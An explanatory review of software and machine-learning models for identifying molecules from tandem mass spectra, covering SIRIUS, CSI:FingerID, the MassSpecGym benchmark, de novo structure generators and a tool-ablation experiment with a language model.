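SIRIUS starts from the measured spectrum, works out the formula, predicts which substructures the molecule contains, and then searches a database for structures that fit. MetFrag and ICEBERG instead start from a candidate structure and predict its fragments. The Mass Spec Skills agent uses SIRIUS for the formula, but SIRIUS can also rank structures with a component called CSI:FingerID.

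Sebastian Böcker's group at the University of Jena released the first version of SIRIUS in 2009. *SIRIUS 4* (Dührkop, Fleischauer and colleagues, 2019) reports that users in 36 countries sent CSI:FingerID 5.8 million queries between July 2016 and August 2018. Bright Giant, which sells SIRIUS to commercial users, says that a 2026 review by Rutz and colleagues calls it the leading suite for this work.

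### Isotope patterns

SIRIUS gets its first evidence about the formula from the spectrum of the intact ions. About 1.1% of carbon atoms weigh 13 units instead of 12. Caffeine has eight carbon atoms, so it produces a second peak about one unit above its main peak, with about 10% of the main peak's intensity, including a small contribution from heavy nitrogen. The formula C6H15N2O3P has a mass within 10 ppm of caffeine's but only six carbon atoms, so its second peak would have about 7.5% of the main peak's intensity.

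Chlorine is easier to spot. About a quarter of chlorine atoms are two units heavier than the rest, so a molecule with one chlorine atom has an extra peak about a third as high as the main one.

In a test on 3,965 compounds, SIRIUS 4 identified the right formula about 62% of the time using isotope patterns alone, and about 86% of the time when it also used the fragments.

### Fragmentation trees

Böcker and Dührkop (2016) explain in *Fragmentation trees reloaded* how SIRIUS uses the fragments. For each possible formula of the whole molecule, the program follows the same steps:

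1. It lists every smaller formula that the molecule's atoms could form and that matches a peak within the mass tolerance.
2. It draws an edge from each formula to every smaller one contained in it. The edge represents a neutral loss, the uncharged piece that breaks off.
3. It scores every edge.
4. It finds the highest-scoring tree that uses at most one formula per peak and gives each fragment a single parent. It treats the leftover peaks as noise.

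SIRIUS then ranks the formulas by the scores of their best trees. In caffeine's tree, the fragment at m/z 110 could come from the fragment at m/z 138 by losing carbon monoxide, or directly from the precursor by losing C3H3NO2. The first route scores higher because carbon monoxide is a common loss and small losses are more frequent than large ones.

The score follows Bayes' rule:

probability of the tree given the spectrum ∝ probability of the spectrum given the tree × prior probability of the tree

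The first term on the right depends on the peaks' intensities and on how closely their masses match the formulas. The prior reflects what chemists know before seeing the spectrum. For example, SIRIUS multiplies the probability by 0.001 for a chemically implausible loss such as C2O.

The phosphorus formula is a good test because it can lose the same two pieces as caffeine. These are the errors for the Orbitrap spectrum from Leipzig:

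| Measured m/z | Caffeine's tree | Tree for C6H15N2O3P |
|---|---|---|
| 195.0878 | C8H11N4O2+ (+0.5 ppm) | C6H16N2O3P+ (−8 ppm) |
| 138.0663 | C6H8N3O+ (+0.7 ppm) | C4H13NO2P+ (−11 ppm) |
| 110.0714 | C5H8N3+ (+0.9 ppm) | C3H13NOP+ (−14 ppm) |

Böcker and Dührkop allowed an error of 10 ppm or 0.002 units, whichever was larger. At these low masses, 0.002 units is enough to allow the rival's two fragments, which a strict 10 ppm limit would rule out. Caffeine's tree still fits the masses much better.

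The prior also favours caffeine. SIRIUS multiplies a formula's probability by 0.25 for each element other than carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, which penalises the rival for its phosphorus. It also compares the number of rings and double bonds with the usual number for a biological molecule of that mass. Caffeine has six and the rival has one, which makes caffeine about 3.4 times as probable. Together the two factors favour caffeine by about 13 to 1.

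These penalties never exclude a formula, so strong evidence from the fragments can outweigh them. For example, SIRIUS correctly identified the ulcer drug famotidine, C8H15N7O2S3, despite its unusually high proportion of nitrogen and sulfur.

Böcker and Dührkop tested the trees on 4,051 compounds:

| Method | Right formula ranked first |
|---|---|
| Formula with the closest mass | 14.6% |
| Closest mass among formulas in PubChem | 17.1% |
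| SIRIUS 3, fragments only | 76.0% |
| SIRIUS 3, fragments and simulated isotope patterns | 81.1% to 89.9% |

They told the program which halogens each compound might contain, which made the task easier. On 874 further compounds from MassBank, SIRIUS 3 got 76.4% right from the fragments. It got more than 94% right on spectra from FIOCRUZ and the Helmholtz Centre in Leipzig, but only 54% on those from a Japanese institute. The Leipzig centre also supplied the two caffeine spectra in the first section. SIRIUS 4, which also used isotope patterns, later reached 93.8% on the spectra from the 2016 CASMI contest.

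A tree can be wrong even when the formula is correct. Mass spectrometrists checked 808 losses in trees from an earlier version and accepted about 78% of them.

### Predicting a fingerprint

A molecular fingerprint is a list of yes-or-no answers about a structure, such as whether it contains two carbon atoms joined by a double bond. Software can calculate the fingerprint of any known structure exactly. For an unknown compound, CSI:FingerID predicts the fingerprint from the spectrum and the fragmentation tree.

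Dührkop, Shen and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Searching molecular structure databases with tandem mass spectra using CSI:FingerID*. They trained a separate support vector machine for each property, using 6,258 compounds of known structure. Each is a classifier that learns to separate compounds that have the property from those that don't.

The classifiers use similarities between the unknown compound and the training compounds. Some similarity measures count shared fragments, and others count shared losses. A measure based on losses links theophylline to caffeine, much as the modified cosine does, because both molecules lose methyl isocyanate.

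For each property, the classifier adds up the similarities and converts the total into a probability:

f = Σ αᵢ × K(unknown, compound i) + b

probability of the property = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(A × f + B))

K is the similarity to training compound i. Training determines the weights αᵢ and the constants b, A and B.

Some properties are too rare in the training data, or leave too little trace in a spectrum, for a classifier to learn them. The 2015 version kept the 1,415 of 2,765 properties that it could predict reasonably well. SIRIUS 4 added more than a thousand other properties and spectra from 11,728 more compounds.

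The prediction does not depend on any structure database. A chemist can therefore inspect the predicted substructures even if nobody has catalogued the molecule.

### Ranking two candidates

CSI:FingerID retrieves the database structures with the right formula and compares their fingerprints with the predicted one. Suppose the unknown is theobromine and the candidates are theobromine and its isomer theophylline. The six properties below are real features of the two molecules, but the probabilities are invented:

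| Property | Predicted probability | Theobromine | Theophylline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fused rings | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| Carbonyl between two nitrogens | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| Methyl on a nitrogen in the five-membered ring | 0.60 | yes | no |
| NH between two carbonyls | 0.80 | yes | no |
| N-methyl between two carbonyls | 0.30 | no | yes |
| Benzene ring | 0.05 | no | no |

In the simplest version of the score, a candidate that has a property gets the predicted probability p, and one that lacks it gets 1 − p. The program multiplies the six numbers:

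theobromine: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.273

theophylline: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.019

Theobromine ranks first by a factor of 14. The fused rings, the carbonyl between two nitrogens and the missing benzene ring don't affect the result because the candidates match on all three. If they matched on every property in the fingerprint, they would tie, even if their spectra were very different.

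Multiplying also treats the properties as independent, but they aren't. The nitrogen between the two carbonyls carries either a hydrogen or a methyl group, so the fourth and fifth rows largely repeat the same evidence. Without the fifth row, theobromine's lead would shrink from 14 to 6. SIRIUS 4 uses a Bayesian network to account for such dependencies.

### How often the first structure is right

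CSI:FingerID's accuracy depends heavily on which database it searches and whether it has trained on the test compounds:

| Version | Test compounds | Database | Test structures in training data | Right structure first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5,923 from Agilent and GNPS | PubChem | none | 34.4% |
| 2015 | the same 5,923 | PubChem | some | 58.5% |
| 2015 | 267 from MassBank | PubChem | all | 68.8% |
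| 2015 | 358 from MassBank | PubChem | none | 17.7% |
| 2016 contest entry | 127 from CASMI | ChemSpider | some | 55.1% |
| 2016, retrained | the same 127 | ChemSpider | none | 27.6% |
| SIRIUS 4, 2019 | the same 127 | ChemSpider | none | 39.4% |
| SIRIUS 4, 2019 | CASMI 2016, positive mode | 0.5 million biomolecules | none | 74.0% |

In 2015 CSI:FingerID performed far better than its competitors. On the 5,923 compounds, its predecessor FingerID reached 13.8% and CFM-ID reached 13.2%. All the programs were given the correct formula, so these figures exclude errors from the formula step.

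The 17.7% for unfamiliar MassBank compounds suggests that results on real samples may also be poor, since most unknown compounds in a real sample are also missing from the training data. Dührkop and Shen's team looked for explanations, such as these compounds having more candidates than the others, but found none convincing.

The SIRIUS 4 paper reports more than 70% correct identifications when searching half a million biomolecules. Searching ChemSpider's much larger collection gave 39.4% for the same contest, although the right structure was in the top ten 74.8% of the time. A small database makes sense for a blood sample, but it would exclude most newly designed drugs. It also makes guessing easier. In the 2015 study, choosing at random among biomolecules with the right formula was correct 30.7% of the time.

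These figures are for old versions. Bright Giant's *SIRIUS 6.3 is here* lists new features but no accuracy figures. One feature generates possible breakdown products of known compounds, which a chemist can search as a custom database. Another lets the chemist redraw a candidate and immediately see how well the new structure fits the predicted fingerprint.

*An end-to-end deep learning framework for translating mass spectra to de-novo molecules* compared its own program, Spec2Mol, with SIRIUS 4 by running SIRIUS 4 on Spec2Mol's test set. It also reports that CSI:FingerID does much worse on compounds outside its training data, but this is not an independent finding, because the paper cites the SIRIUS developers' results as evidence.

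### COSMIC and wrong first choices

COSMIC estimates how much to trust CSI:FingerID's top-ranked structure, without changing the ranking. Hoffmann, Nothias and colleagues (2021) describe COSMIC in *High-confidence structural annotation of metabolites absent from spectral libraries*.

A high ranking score does not by itself show that a candidate is correct, because a spectrum may have thousands of wrong candidates and one of them can score highly by chance. COSMIC therefore uses the scores of PubChem candidates to estimate how often a score this good would arise by chance. A second classifier combines this estimate with other clues, the most informative of which include the score gap between the top two candidates and the number of candidates.

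Hoffmann and colleagues fixed in advance whether each clue should raise or lower confidence, so a chance pattern in the training data can't make a better score count against a structure.

On the 2016 contest data, COSMIC scored 0.82 at separating right first choices from wrong ones, where guessing would score 0.5. On the same measure, the ordinary scores of CSI:FingerID, MetFrag, CFM-ID and a version of MAGMa achieved 0.40 to 0.55. With a biomolecule database, COSMIC could select 57 correct structures from 123 spectra while keeping the share of wrong ones below 10%. With ChemSpider, it could select only 16 correct structures from 127 spectra before the first error.

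Hoffmann and colleagues also ran larger, more realistic tests. They added noise to some spectra and kept the 17% to 23% of compounds that were missing from the database. CSI:FingerID's top-ranked structure was correct for 35% to 60% of the spectra, depending on the data set, noise and collision energy.

In one of these tests, nine of the 151 structures with a confidence score above 0.886 were wrong. For seven of the nine, the database did not contain the right structure, and COSMIC gave a high score to a closely related one. The score therefore cannot reliably show that a molecule is missing from the database when a similar one is present. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn against reading the score as a probability, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right.

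COSMIC is still useful for choosing which results to follow up. It picked out 1,715 high-confidence structures that had no library spectrum when applied to 17,400 public experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues also used it to propose 12 previously unreported bile acids. They confirmed two by comparing them with synthesised samples and supported nine others by examining the data manually, which is weaker evidence.

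### CANOPUS and compound classes

A chemist who cannot determine a molecule's exact structure may still be able to identify its class. Theophylline and paraxanthine, for instance, are both xanthines. CANOPUS, another component of SIRIUS, predicts such classes without a list of candidate structures. It covers 2,497 classes, according to *Advances in decomposing complex metabolite mixtures using substructure- and network-based computational metabolomics*.

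*Machine learning spectroscopy to advance computation and analysis* outlines the two stages of CANOPUS. Support vector machines first predict a fingerprint from the spectrum, and a neural network then predicts compound classes from the fingerprint. This split lets the neural network learn from structures that have no measured spectrum, because software can calculate their fingerprints.

A compound's class can be enough to decide which signals to investigate further. NPLinker, a program that links microbial genes to the compounds they produce, uses CANOPUS to check whether a compound's class fits the genes. By default, it uses CANOPUS only for molecules below 850 Da and another program for heavier ones, according to *Enhanced correlation-based linking of biosynthetic gene clusters to their metabolic products*.

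A class prediction can still be wrong, because CANOPUS uses the same kind of predicted fingerprint as the structure ranking. If the spectrum has too few fragments to reveal the substructures, CANOPUS also has little information for predicting the class.

### Time, licences and expertise

In 2015, a full CSI:FingerID analysis took 7 minutes 39 seconds per compound on average on one processor core, compared with 3 minutes 31 seconds for MetFrag. SIRIUS 4 made the formula step more than 200 times faster. It processed the 3,965 compounds from the isotope test in 5 hours 41 minutes, but the 3,850 lightest accounted for only 25 minutes of that time. Heavy molecules take longer because SIRIUS may have to build thousands of trees, one for each possible formula.

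SIRIUS 4 builds the trees on the user's computer, then uploads them with the spectra to a server that predicts the fingerprints. This could be a problem for a company that wants to keep its spectra private. The code for SIRIUS 4 is open source under the GNU General Public License, but access to the server is licensed separately. According to Böcker Lab's *account and license*, the Jena service is free for academic and non-commercial use, while companies must ask Bright Giant for a price. It isn't clear whether Google's plugin covers this for commercial users, or whether the agent needs the server if it only calculates formulas.

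SIRIUS has a graphical interface, so users can run it without programming, but they must understand their data. For *Bioactive Compounds Discovery from French Guiana Plant Extracts Through Antitubercular Screening*, researchers submitted more than 24,000 signals. They had to specify the instrument type, the mass tolerance (10 ppm) and the possible adducts, and they chose eight databases. They also added compounds already reported in the plants studied.

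The results need interpretation too. In *Impact of in vitro phytohormone treatments on the metabolome*, a study of a liverwort, researchers considered both COSMIC's score and one from ZODIAC, which checks formulas against related compounds in the same data set. They also compared the fragments with each proposed structure by hand, and assigned only a compound class when the two did not match.

### SIRIUS, DeepMind's test and other AI interfaces

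These accuracy figures cannot be compared directly with the Mass Spec Skills agent's 97%, because the compounds and databases differ. The reported results of Google DeepMind's test cover only Gemini models and do not include a SIRIUS score on the same 100 Enamine spectra.

Running CSI:FingerID on those spectra would help explain the 97%. It would have to search PubChem, and its training data would have to exclude the test compounds. If it also ranked about 90% of the correct structures first, the Enamine compounds would probably be unusually easy to identify. If it ranked only about 40% first, library matches would be a more likely explanation for the agent's success.

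The German company mzio is also adding AI to mass spectrometry software. SelectScience's *mzassist adds AI to mass spectrometry* describes its product, mzassist, as a control layer for data processing that works with different manufacturers' instruments and helps optimise settings. mzio also makes the data analysis platform mzmine. Users can start SIRIUS directly from mzmine through an integration that Bright Giant (2025) announced on 11 November 2025. An assistant for mzmine could in principle use that connection, but it isn't clear whether mzassist does.

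HolobiomicsLab's *MetaboT* uses language models to translate a researcher's question into a query for a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about samples, spectra and compounds. It can help researchers find and combine existing results, whereas the Mass Spec Skills agent starts from an unidentified spectrum.

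## Models that propose structures from the spectrum alone

CSI:FingerID can predict a molecule's substructures without a database, but it needs a database to turn them into a structure. If no database contains the molecule, a program has to generate the structure itself. On the main public benchmark, the best of these programs get about one structure in ten right, even when given the molecular formula.

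### The MassSpecGym benchmark

*MassSpecGym* has 231,000 spectra of 29,000 molecules. Its developers collected most of them from MoNA, MassBank and GNPS, and about a third of the molecules came from their own new measurements. They discarded any spectrum in which plausible fragments explained less than half of the total intensity.

The benchmark sets three tasks. In de novo generation, a program proposes a structure from a spectrum. An easier version of this task also gives the program the true formula. In retrieval, the task behind the ICEBERG and GLACIER scores above, the program ranks a list of candidates. In spectrum simulation, it predicts a spectrum from a structure.

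The developers also made sure that the test molecules differ from the training molecules. They measured this by counting the bonds that two molecules do not share, ignoring bonds to hydrogen:

distance = bonds in A + bonds in B − 2 × bonds in common

Theobromine and theophylline have 14 such bonds each and share 13, so the distance is 14 + 14 − 2 × 13 = 2. Earlier benchmarks excluded only exact matches to test molecules from the training set, so a program could be trained on theobromine and then tested on theophylline. In MassSpecGym, every test molecule is at a distance of at least 10 from every training molecule.

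### Why the scores are far below 97%

Google DeepMind's agent could search PubChem for candidates. A de novo program on MassSpecGym must work out every bond from the spectrum, and sometimes the formula, without a list of candidates. MassSpecGym's test compounds were also deliberately chosen to differ from the training compounds, whereas every compound in DeepMind's test had a public spectrum.

Asher and colleagues found all but 10 of MassSpecGym's 2,992 distinct test compounds in PubChem, so an agent with internet access could look for most of them there. The task is de novo only because of the benchmark's rules.

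### From spectrum to fingerprint to molecule

Most current programs have two parts. An encoder converts the spectrum into a description of the molecule, usually a fingerprint, and a decoder generates a structure that fits it.

As in CANOPUS, this split lets the second part learn from structures that have no measured spectrum. *DiffMS* (2025), which describes one of these programs, notes that developers can generate almost unlimited fingerprint-structure pairs to train the decoder, but have only tens of thousands of spectrum-structure pairs to train the encoder.

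Many programs use the same encoder, MIST, which assigns a formula to each peak and predicts a Morgan fingerprint from those formulas. Each entry in the fingerprint records whether the molecule contains a particular atom with particular surroundings, up to two bonds away.

Chemists compare fingerprints with the Tanimoto similarity:

Tanimoto similarity = features in both molecules ÷ features in at least one

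It is 1 for identical fingerprints and 0 when two molecules share no features. In the previous section's example, five of the six properties occur in theobromine, theophylline or both, and two occur in both, so their similarity is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The sixth property, a benzene ring, does not count because neither molecule has one. Real fingerprints have thousands of entries, but moving a methyl group still changes the surroundings of several atoms.

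On the MassSpecGym test set, the version of MIST that Liu and colleagues recommend predicts fingerprints with an average similarity of only 0.433 to the true ones, so the decoder usually starts from a fingerprint with many errors.

### MS-GPT step by step

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-GPT*, designed a decoder to cope with these errors. It is a small language model with 150 million parameters that writes molecules in SAFE, a text notation that spells out a structure fragment by fragment. They trained it on about 100 million structures, without any spectra, to write the molecule that belongs to a given fingerprint and formula. For a new spectrum, the program works as follows:

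1. MIST gives each of the fingerprint's 4,096 features a probability.
2. The program turns the probabilities into yes-or-no answers. A low threshold lets in features that the molecule lacks, and a high one drops real features, so MS-GPT uses 20 thresholds and gets 20 fingerprints.
3. The decoder writes five molecules for each fingerprint, 100 in total.
4. The program merges duplicates and ranks the structures by whether they have the right formula, how often the decoder wrote them and how well they fit the predicted probabilities.

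Zhao and colleagues chose the range of thresholds so that the fingerprints would have a realistic number of features, averaging 0.85 to 1.25 times the average for the molecules used to train the encoder.

They also trained the decoder a little further on MIST's imperfect fingerprints. On MassSpecGym, given the true formula, this raised Top-1 accuracy, the share of spectra for which the first-ranked structure is right, from 9.27% to 10.22%. Using several thresholds helps too, since the best single threshold reached 7.97% without the extra training.

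Generating more molecules improved the results only modestly. With 1,000 molecules per spectrum instead of 100, the share of spectra with the right structure among the candidates rose from 14.49% to 18.77%, but Top-1 accuracy rose only to 10.75%. Even with 1,000 molecules, the decoder did not generate the right structure for about four in five spectra, so better ranking could not have helped with those.

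The encoder seems to be the main obstacle. On MassSpecGym, MS-GPT found almost no correct structures when all 20 fingerprints had a similarity below 0.5 to the true fingerprint.

### Other ways to write the molecule

MS-GPT writes a molecule from left to right and cannot go back to correct a mistake. *FRIGID* (Bohde, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a decoder that starts with a row of blanks and fills in whichever position it can predict most confidently. ICEBERG then simulates the fragments of the finished molecule. If a predicted fragment does not appear in the measured spectrum, FRIGID blanks out the part of the molecule responsible and fills it in again.

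In Liu and colleagues' re-evaluation, again with the true formula, ten rounds of these corrections raised FRIGID's Top-1 accuracy only from 8.21% to 9.05%, despite taking a lot of computing time. The share of spectra with the right structure in the top ten rose more, from 9.82% to 12.23%.

DiffMS represents the molecule as a table of atoms instead of text. The formula fixes which atoms are in the table, and each cell gives the bond between two of them, if there is one. The decoder starts with random bonds and revises them step by step until they form a molecule. DiffMS ranks the results only by how often it generates each one, as does *FlowMS* (2026).

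*De novo molecular structure elucidation from mass spectra via flow matching* (Mqawass, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents MSFlow, which also turns a random starting point into a molecule. It replaces the fingerprint with a description meant to preserve more information about the structure, which could matter because different molecules can have the same fingerprint. Mqawass and colleagues report that MSFlow correctly translates up to 45% of spectra. That figure is not directly comparable with the others here because Liu and colleagues' corrected ranking does not include MSFlow.

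### DreaMS and unlabelled spectra

Laboratories have published far more spectra of unidentified compounds than of identified ones. *Self-supervised learning of molecular representations from millions of tandem mass spectra using DreaMS* (Bushuiev, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2025) describes DreaMS, a neural network trained on millions of these unidentified spectra. It was trained on two tasks that don't require knowing the compounds' structures. It learned to predict peaks that had been hidden in each spectrum, and to predict which of two compounds leaves the chromatography column first.

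DreaMS converts a spectrum into a list of numbers rather than proposing a structure. Spectra of similar molecules tend to get similar lists, so chemists can compare these lists to search a library for the same compound or a related one, much as they would use the modified cosine. Developers can also train the network further on identified spectra for a particular task.

Liu and colleagues built one such system by pairing DreaMS with a network that reads SMILES strings, and tested it on retrieval. It ranked the right structure first for 82.41% of spectra, but only because the right answers were written in a different SMILES style from the other candidates. After they made the style uniform, the score fell to 6.70%. This is a poor result for that pairing, but the experiment did not test how useful DreaMS is for finding related spectra.

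To support this kind of training, MassSpecGym includes 24 million unlabelled spectra from the public repository MassIVE.

### Near misses

Top-1 accuracy gives no credit for a structure with one group in the wrong place, even though it could tell a chemist what kind of compound is in the sample. MS-GPT's first-ranked structures on MassSpecGym have an average Tanimoto similarity of 0.39 to the right ones. That average includes the exact matches, which score 1. Without them it is about 0.32:

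(0.39 − 0.102 × 1) ÷ 0.898 = 0.32

The typical wrong answer is therefore not very close to the true structure, but some are. Zhao and colleagues also counted close matches, which they defined as a similarity of at least 0.675 using a different kind of fingerprint. About 35% of MS-GPT's first-ranked structures met this threshold. Since 10% were exactly right, the first-ranked structure was wrong but similar for about a quarter of all spectra. A chemist cannot tell from the output alone which answers are close.

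Acikalin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEMS*, try to correct structures that are nearly right. Their program starts from up to five PubChem structures with the right formula and edits them step by step. Each edit breaks two bonds and reconnects the atoms differently, so the formula stays the same. For example, a single edit can turn theobromine into theophylline by swapping the hydrogen on nitrogen 1 with the methyl group on nitrogen 7.

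A neural network compares the current structure's fingerprint with the one MIST predicted and picks edits to the structure that should bring the two fingerprints closer. After three rounds, the program ranks the structures by how well they fit the prediction and how many starting points led to each.

Acikalin and colleagues removed the right structure from PubChem before each search. On NPLIB1, a benchmark of natural products, at least 73% of spectra still had a starting structure within three edits of the right one. Given the true formula, GEMS ranked the right structure first for 29.64% of the test spectra in NPLIB1 and 30.22% in MassSpecGym. The whole NPLIB1 test took GEMS about 3.3 minutes, compared with 26.2 hours for FRIGID.

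GEMS can find a molecule that is missing from PubChem, but it benefits when PubChem contains a closely related molecule. A simple search that tried every possible single edit, without the neural network, matched or beat the earlier programs, so much of the improvement probably comes from good starting structures. GEMS still beat the earlier programs when Acikalin and colleagues removed every starting structure with a similarity of 0.7 or more to the correct one.

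### Close relatives in the training data

MassSpecGym keeps its own training and test molecules apart, but developers often train on additional structures, and many remove only exact copies of the test molecules. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy was much higher for test molecules with close relatives in the training data. In one case, a decoder received a poor fingerprint, with a similarity of only 0.61 to the true one, but still produced the correct molecule by slightly changing a training molecule that had a similarity of 0.98 to the answer.

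The encoder can cause a larger problem. Its developers often train it on simulated spectra because measured ones are scarce. For FRIGID's first encoder, they simulated spectra of PubChem molecules that they had selected for their resemblance to the MassSpecGym test molecules. Two programs used this encoder, and another encoder inflated the score of MolForge, a decoder that other researchers had combined with MIST:

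| Program | Top-1 with the problematic encoder | Top-1 with the recommended encoder |
|---|---|---|
| MolForge | 31.75% | 3.29% |
| FRIGID | 18.29% | 9.05% |
| MS-GPT | 24.81% | 10.22% |

All the programs were given the true formula. MolForge's encoder also had a programming error that affected spectra processed in groups. Its accuracy was 31.75% when it processed 24 spectra at a time but 10.73% when it processed them one at a time. Liu and colleagues could not reproduce the encoder from its documented training method.

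Simulated spectra are still useful if developers choose the molecules without looking at the test set. Liu and colleagues trained MIST on simulated spectra of 4 million molecules outside the test set, using a simulator that was not trained on the test data. This raised the average similarity of its fingerprints from 0.262 to 0.433. When they also included the test molecules and trained the simulator on the test spectra, the similarity rose to 0.475.

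Even the recommended encoder was trained on some molecules fairly similar to those in the test set. The 4 million molecules are all more than 2 away from every test molecule, but the benchmark's own training molecules are at least 10 away. The corrected scores may therefore still somewhat overstate performance on truly unfamiliar compounds.

MS-GPT seems to depend less on having structures similar to the test molecules in its decoder's training data. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the decoder on 50 million structures, none with a similarity of 0.7 or more to any test molecule, accuracy fell from 10.22% to 8.49%. The smaller training set may account for part of that drop.

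A chemist looking for new drug metabolites would want a model trained on similar compounds, because a metabolite usually resembles the drug. On NPLIB1, whose test molecules resemble its training molecules, MS-GPT reached 17.09%. But FRIGID's developers selected training molecules for their resemblance to the test molecules, and nobody can do that for a compound that is still unknown.

### The record on MassSpecGym

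*MassSpecGym* introduced the benchmark and tested three simple programs on it. None produced a correct structure, with or without the formula. Without the formula, the two neural networks' first answers were on average further from the correct molecule than those of the third program, which assembled valid molecules at random. *De Novo Molecular Generation from Mass Spectra via Many-Body Enhanced Diffusion* (2026) later reported 7.58% for MBGen, a model related to DiffMS that also accounts for how bonds affect each other.

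| First reported | Program | Top-1 accuracy | True formula given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Three simple programs | 0% | tested with and without |
| February 2025 | DiffMS | 2.30% | yes |
| February 2026 | MBGen | 7.58% | yes |
| April 2026 | FRIGID | 18.29%, revised to 9.05% | yes |
| July 2026 | MS-GPT | 23.9%, revised to 10.22% | yes |
| July 2026 | MS-GPT with predicted formulas | 5.38% to 6.83% | no |
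| October 2026 | GEMS, starting from PubChem structures | 30.22% | yes |

Asher and colleagues used MS-GPT in their experiment as the leading public program as of August, and in November they still gave 23.9% as the best result. That figure appears to come from the first version of the MS-GPT paper, which used FRIGID's problematic encoder. Zhao and colleagues have since corrected the figure for that encoder to 24.81% and now report 10.22% as their main result.

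GEMS has the highest score, but it has the advantage of PubChem's structures. It also uses a pretrained MIST encoder, so its 30.22% score would need revising if that encoder were trained on molecules chosen to resemble the test set.

All these scores ignore stereochemistry. When Liu and colleagues required the full InChIKey to match, FRIGID's 9.05% fell to 4.97%.

The formula matters more. Zhao and colleagues predicted it with a program called MIST-CF, whose first choice was right for only 39.49% of the MassSpecGym spectra. SIRIUS did much better in its own tests, but those tests used other compounds and sometimes included isotope patterns, which MassSpecGym does not provide. MS-GPT's accuracy fell to 5.38% when it used MIST-CF's first choice. Dividing the 100 molecules among the five most likely formulas raised accuracy to 6.83%, because the right formula was among those five for 64.32%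 of spectra.

*MARLIN* (Che, 2026) describes a model that doesn't need a formula to start from, because it writes the structure directly and the formula follows from that. MARLIN gets the formula right about as often as a dedicated formula predictor, and on NPLIB1 it was the most accurate of the programs tested without the true formula.

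## An experiment that gave a language model one tool at a time

Google DeepMind tested Gemini with all the mass spectrometry skills and with none of them, so its results cannot show which tools mattered. In August 2026, Asher and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, the same 100 spectra several times, adding tools one by one. The researchers work for Matterworks, a Massachusetts company that sells models for interpreting spectra, and all of them own shares in it.

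Most earlier studies of such agents also compared a model that had all the tools with one that had none. The MSAgent paper, for example, compares a language model that has more than 50 tools with GPT-4o without any.

### Documented and undocumented compounds

A language model can name a compound by working out its structure or by recalling it from training text. AI companies rarely disclose their training text, so Asher and colleagues used the number of papers about a compound to estimate how much the training text covered it.

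All 100 compounds came from the MassSpecGym test set. The 50 documented compounds each have a common name and at least 100 linked records in PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers. The 50 undocumented ones have no PubMed records and only a systematic name, which chemists derive from the structure by fixed rules. The team drew the undocumented compounds at random and paired each with the documented compound closest to it in precursor m/z and number of fragment peaks. The adduct also matched in 48 pairs, and the instrument type matched in 41. The median collision energy was 45 eV for the documented compounds and 30 eV for the undocumented ones.

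Half of the 100 spectra came from documented compounds, a much larger share than in the test set as a whole. Of the 2,982 test compounds that the team could find in PubChem, only 268 (9%) had 100 or more PubMed records, and 1,290 (43%) had none. An average over the 100 spectra therefore overstates the performance of any method that does better on well-known compounds.

For each spectrum, Claude received the peaks, the precursor m/z, the instrument settings and the correct molecular formula, and had to propose five structures in order of likelihood. It could not use the internet or run code, so it had no access to PubChem or a spectral library. When it had tools, it was instructed to write down its own candidates before calling any of them, because seeing a list of plausible structures first could influence its judgment.

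### What each tool added

The first tool, subformula annotation, lists the formulas that could explain each peak. The second, GLACIER, predicts the spectrum of any structure Claude checks. The third is a de novo generator, for which the team tried FRIGID, MS-GPT and LSM-GEN. Matterworks, the company that makes LSM-GEN, has not disclosed the model's design.

| Tools available to Claude | Top-1, documented | Top-1, undocumented |
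|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 2% |
| Annotation | 62% | 2% |
| Annotation and spectrum prediction | 56% | 2% |
| Annotation, spectrum prediction and FRIGID | 68% | 12% |
| Annotation, spectrum prediction and MS-GPT | 86% | 26% |
| Annotation, spectrum prediction and LSM-GEN | 80% | 38% |

Each compound accounts for two percentage points, so the 2% is a single correct answer. The rise from 52% to 62% is five compounds and could be due to chance, as could FRIGID's 12%. The improvements with MS-GPT and LSM-GEN are too large to be due to chance.

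Annotation and spectrum prediction help Claude test a structure, but it has to think of the structure first. In nearly all the failures, neither Claude nor its tools proposed the correct structure. In every run, Claude had the correct structure but ranked it too low in at most 14% of the errors.

The spectrum predictor helped less than might be expected, given how poorly language models predict spectra themselves. *General Intelligence-based Fragmentation (GIF)* tested several on MassSpecGym, and even with the method's built-in checks and corrections, the predicted spectra reached a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to the measured ones. But better predictions don't help Claude find the right molecule if it isn't among the candidates.

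Without tools, Claude also used up its 64,000-token allowance before answering on 54% of the undocumented spectra and 32% of the documented ones, and the team then had to ask it for an answer based on its analysis so far. With LSM-GEN, this happened on only 6% of the undocumented spectra. A larger allowance might have raised the 2% a little, but the team did not try one.

The scores with generators are probably too high for truly unfamiliar compounds. All three generators used encoders trained on the simulated spectra made for FRIGID. These appear to be the spectra that Liu and colleagues criticised because their molecules resembled the test compounds. Replacing the encoder trained on them more than halved MS-GPT's accuracy on the full benchmark, but Claude's 2% does not depend on the encoder.

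Claude also started with the correct formula, which a chemist would first have to work out. Finding the formula may be less of an obstacle than MS-GPT's results with predicted formulas suggested. Asher and colleagues cite a result in which MS4MS, a system of several language-model agents, got 92.0% of formulas right on the same test set.

### Recalling a compound or working it out

Asher and colleagues conclude that Claude without tools mostly recalls compounds. It was 26 times as accurate on documented compounds as on undocumented ones, although the two groups' spectra were similar in mass and number of peaks. LSM-GEN on its own identified 32% of the undocumented compounds and MS-GPT identified 18%, so the spectra of those compounds contained usable information.

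The generators also did worse on undocumented compounds, but only by a factor of about two to four. They don't use papers, so the number of papers cannot be the direct cause. Well-studied compounds tend to have more relatives in PubChem, and the documented compounds had closer relatives in the encoders' training data, with a median similarity of 0.90 to the nearest one, compared with 0.82 for the undocumented compounds. Chemical differences between the two groups may also explain some of Claude's 50-point gap.

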